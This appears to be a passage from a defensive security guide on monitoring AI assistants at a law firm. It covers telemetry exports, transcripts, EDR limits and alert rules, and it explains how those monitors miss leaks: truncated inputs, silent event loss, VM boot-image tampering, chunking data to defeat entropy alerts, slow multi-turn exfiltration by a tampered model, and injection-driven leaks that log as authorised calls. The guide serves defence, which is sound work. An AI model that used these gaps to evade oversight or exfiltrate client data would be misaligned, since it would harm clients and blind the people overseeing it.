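Between tests, the firm has to rely on monitoring. Cowork can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records to a server called a collector. According to Anthropic, Cowork exports events for prompts, model responses, requests to the model, errors, tool results and decisions to allow or refuse a tool. An identifier called `prompt.id` links all the events triggered by one prompt. Niemi, who describes how the software company Elastic monitors its own engineers, reports that Claude Code exports the same types of event as Cowork, so one set of alert rules can cover much of both products.

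By default, current versions of Claude Desktop leave content out of the events they export. The event for a web fetch records that the tool ran and for how long, but not the address. To record addresses, search queries and shell commands, an administrator has to add `toolDetails` to the `otlpContentCapture` key on each device. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone and scheduled tasks in the cloud never export content, even with this setting. Some older desktop versions export content when the key is missing.

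Cowork also shortens long inputs. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it cut each string at 512 characters and the whole input at about 4,000. A 250-character web address fits, but a long shell command might lose the part that names its destination.

Data could also leave through the collector. When a session runs in the virtual machine and the organisation restricts egress, Cowork adds the collector's host name to the session's allowlist. If the host belongs to a monitoring company with many customers, code might send data there using another customer's key, much as it did through the Files API. The firm should include the collector in its boundary tests.

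#### Transcripts

Enterprise customers can also retrieve transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, usually within minutes. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript of a session on a laptop includes search queries and the code that Claude ran, but not the search results. The API cuts off each tool input at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more. It does not mask passwords or personal data, so the customer has to restrict who can read the transcripts.

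Anthropic compiles these transcripts from requests that reach its model, so they show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If a script contacts five servers, the transcript contains the script and any output the program returned to Claude. The IT manager has to infer the connections or find them in a firewall log. Sessions under a lawyer's personal account do not appear in the transcripts.

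### What ChatGPT's records contain

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar service for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Elastic, which sells software for searching such logs, lists separate records for sign-ins, administrator changes, connected apps, Codex, workspace agents and conversations. The app records include the request sent to a connector and any items it returned, while the conversation records include the messages and the tools used.

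This list does not establish that the export includes every search query and fetched address. A company can check by asking ChatGPT to search for an invented word and then looking for that word in the records. According to Elastic, OpenAI keeps the records for no more than 30 days, so the company should also copy them on a schedule. OpenAI says that turning on Lockdown Mode does not change which records are available.

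### What the records leave out

With provider-side tools, a customer can record the model's request to the tool but cannot see the connections that follow. The customer's logs will not include the redirects that a hosted fetch followed, the domain names it looked up or the search company that received a query.

A leak can also look like normal work. Anthropic points out that when hostile content leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Other services' logs can provide independent evidence, and Harmonic Security treats each connected service's log as the authoritative record when Claude works in shared channels.

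According to Anthropic, if the collector is unreachable in the Claude Desktop set-up for other model providers, the application keeps working but discards the events without showing an error. A company can detect the loss by running a harmless task every morning and investigating if the task's event does not arrive.

#### Security software and the virtual machine

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors the programs, files and connections on a laptop. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system and list of running programs. EDR software on the laptop therefore detects the program that runs the virtual machine but cannot inspect the activity inside it.

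Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* describes how malware already on a laptop could run its own code where EDR software cannot detect it. The malware could change the files from which Cowork's virtual machine starts, because the user's account can change them and Cowork does not check their integrity before using them. Elastic's rule raises an alert when any program other than Claude changes these files.

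Anthropic says companies can now install their EDR sensor inside the virtual machine on macOS and Windows. The feature is in beta and does not cover cloud sessions. When Claude Desktop is set up for other model providers, it reports whether the installation succeeded, but a success event shows only that the installation script finished without an error, and the sensor may have stopped since. An administrator can check by running the EDR vendor's harmless test inside the virtual machine and looking for the alert in the security console.

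### Alert rules and what they miss

An alert on new hosts works well for the court agent, which should contact only eight courts, so any other host deserves investigation. The same alert works badly for litigators, whose research takes them to new sites every day. If 50 litigators each open four new sites a day, the rule produces 200 alerts daily, and reviewers will soon stop reading them. The rule also misses leaks through familiar hosts.

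Alerts on long inputs can detect a whole document in a web address, but not a client's name. Alerts on random-looking text are meant to find access keys. They usually measure entropy, the average number of bits per character, based on how often each character occurs in the string. A string of *m* different characters scores log₂ *m*, the maximum for its length. A random key of 32 letters and digits usually scores above 4. But many harmless addresses contain random session codes that can trigger the same alerts, and a client's name in plain letters looks no more random than any other word.

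Splitting data into short pieces defeats this measure almost completely. Each four-character piece in Lan and colleagues' experiment can score at most log₂ 4 = 2, while "judgment", which has eight different letters, scores 3. A threshold low enough to catch the pieces would therefore also flag ordinary legal searches.

Detecting slow leaks requires rules that add up requests over time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows that a model an attacker has tampered with can leak more of a user's details with each turn of a conversation. The firm could total the number of addresses and the amount of text that each user's assistant sends to each host over 30 days. This would expose crude attempts to split data across requests, but not an attacker who uses several hosts or needs only a few bits.

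The most useful alerts are for events that should never occur, because they have few innocent explanations:

- a search or fetch in the files organisation, where both tools are off
- a canary hit outside a scheduled test
- a decoy client name, planted in the document store, in a search query or web address

Before relying on the other rules, the IT manager can run them for two weeks without sending notifications and count how many alerts each produces. The manager should then narrow or remove any rule whose alerts nobody has time to follow up.

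### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New feature, tool or connector | Add a row and run boundary tests on it |
| New application version | Boundary tests on each platform |
| New model | Behaviour tests |
| New role, or a member joins another group | Boundary tests from an account with the combined roles |
| Changed documentation | Tests of every route that the change mentions |

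A new version can add a network path that the old tests did not cover. For example, Claude Desktop gained an option to give the Cowork virtual machine an IPv6 address. A canary that accepts only IPv4 connections would miss connections made over IPv6.

Documentation changes can affect monitoring too. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that its audit logs and Compliance API did not include Cowork activity. By October, the Compliance API included it. A firm that had not rechecked would not have known it could retrieve transcripts. Saving dated copies of the relevant pages and comparing them each month makes such changes easy to find. Some changes are not announced, so the firm should also run its main boundary tests every week.

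### First steps after an alert

1. Turn off the route and end the session, which may otherwise keep its old settings. Nobody should wipe the laptop, which holds the history of local sessions.
2. Copy the transcripts, collector events, and proxy and firewall logs before any of them expire.
3. Use `prompt.id` to trace what the assistant read and sent. If the records do not contain the content, assume that anything the session could read may have left.
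4. Replace every password and key that the session could reach.
5. Find the page, file or pasted prompt that caused the request. Check memories, connected folders and scheduled tasks as well. A person should read the text in a plain viewer, because an assistant used for the investigation might follow it.
6. Tell the partner responsible for the client, who can decide whether the firm has to notify anyone.
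7. Close the gap and repeat the boundary test before turning the route back on.
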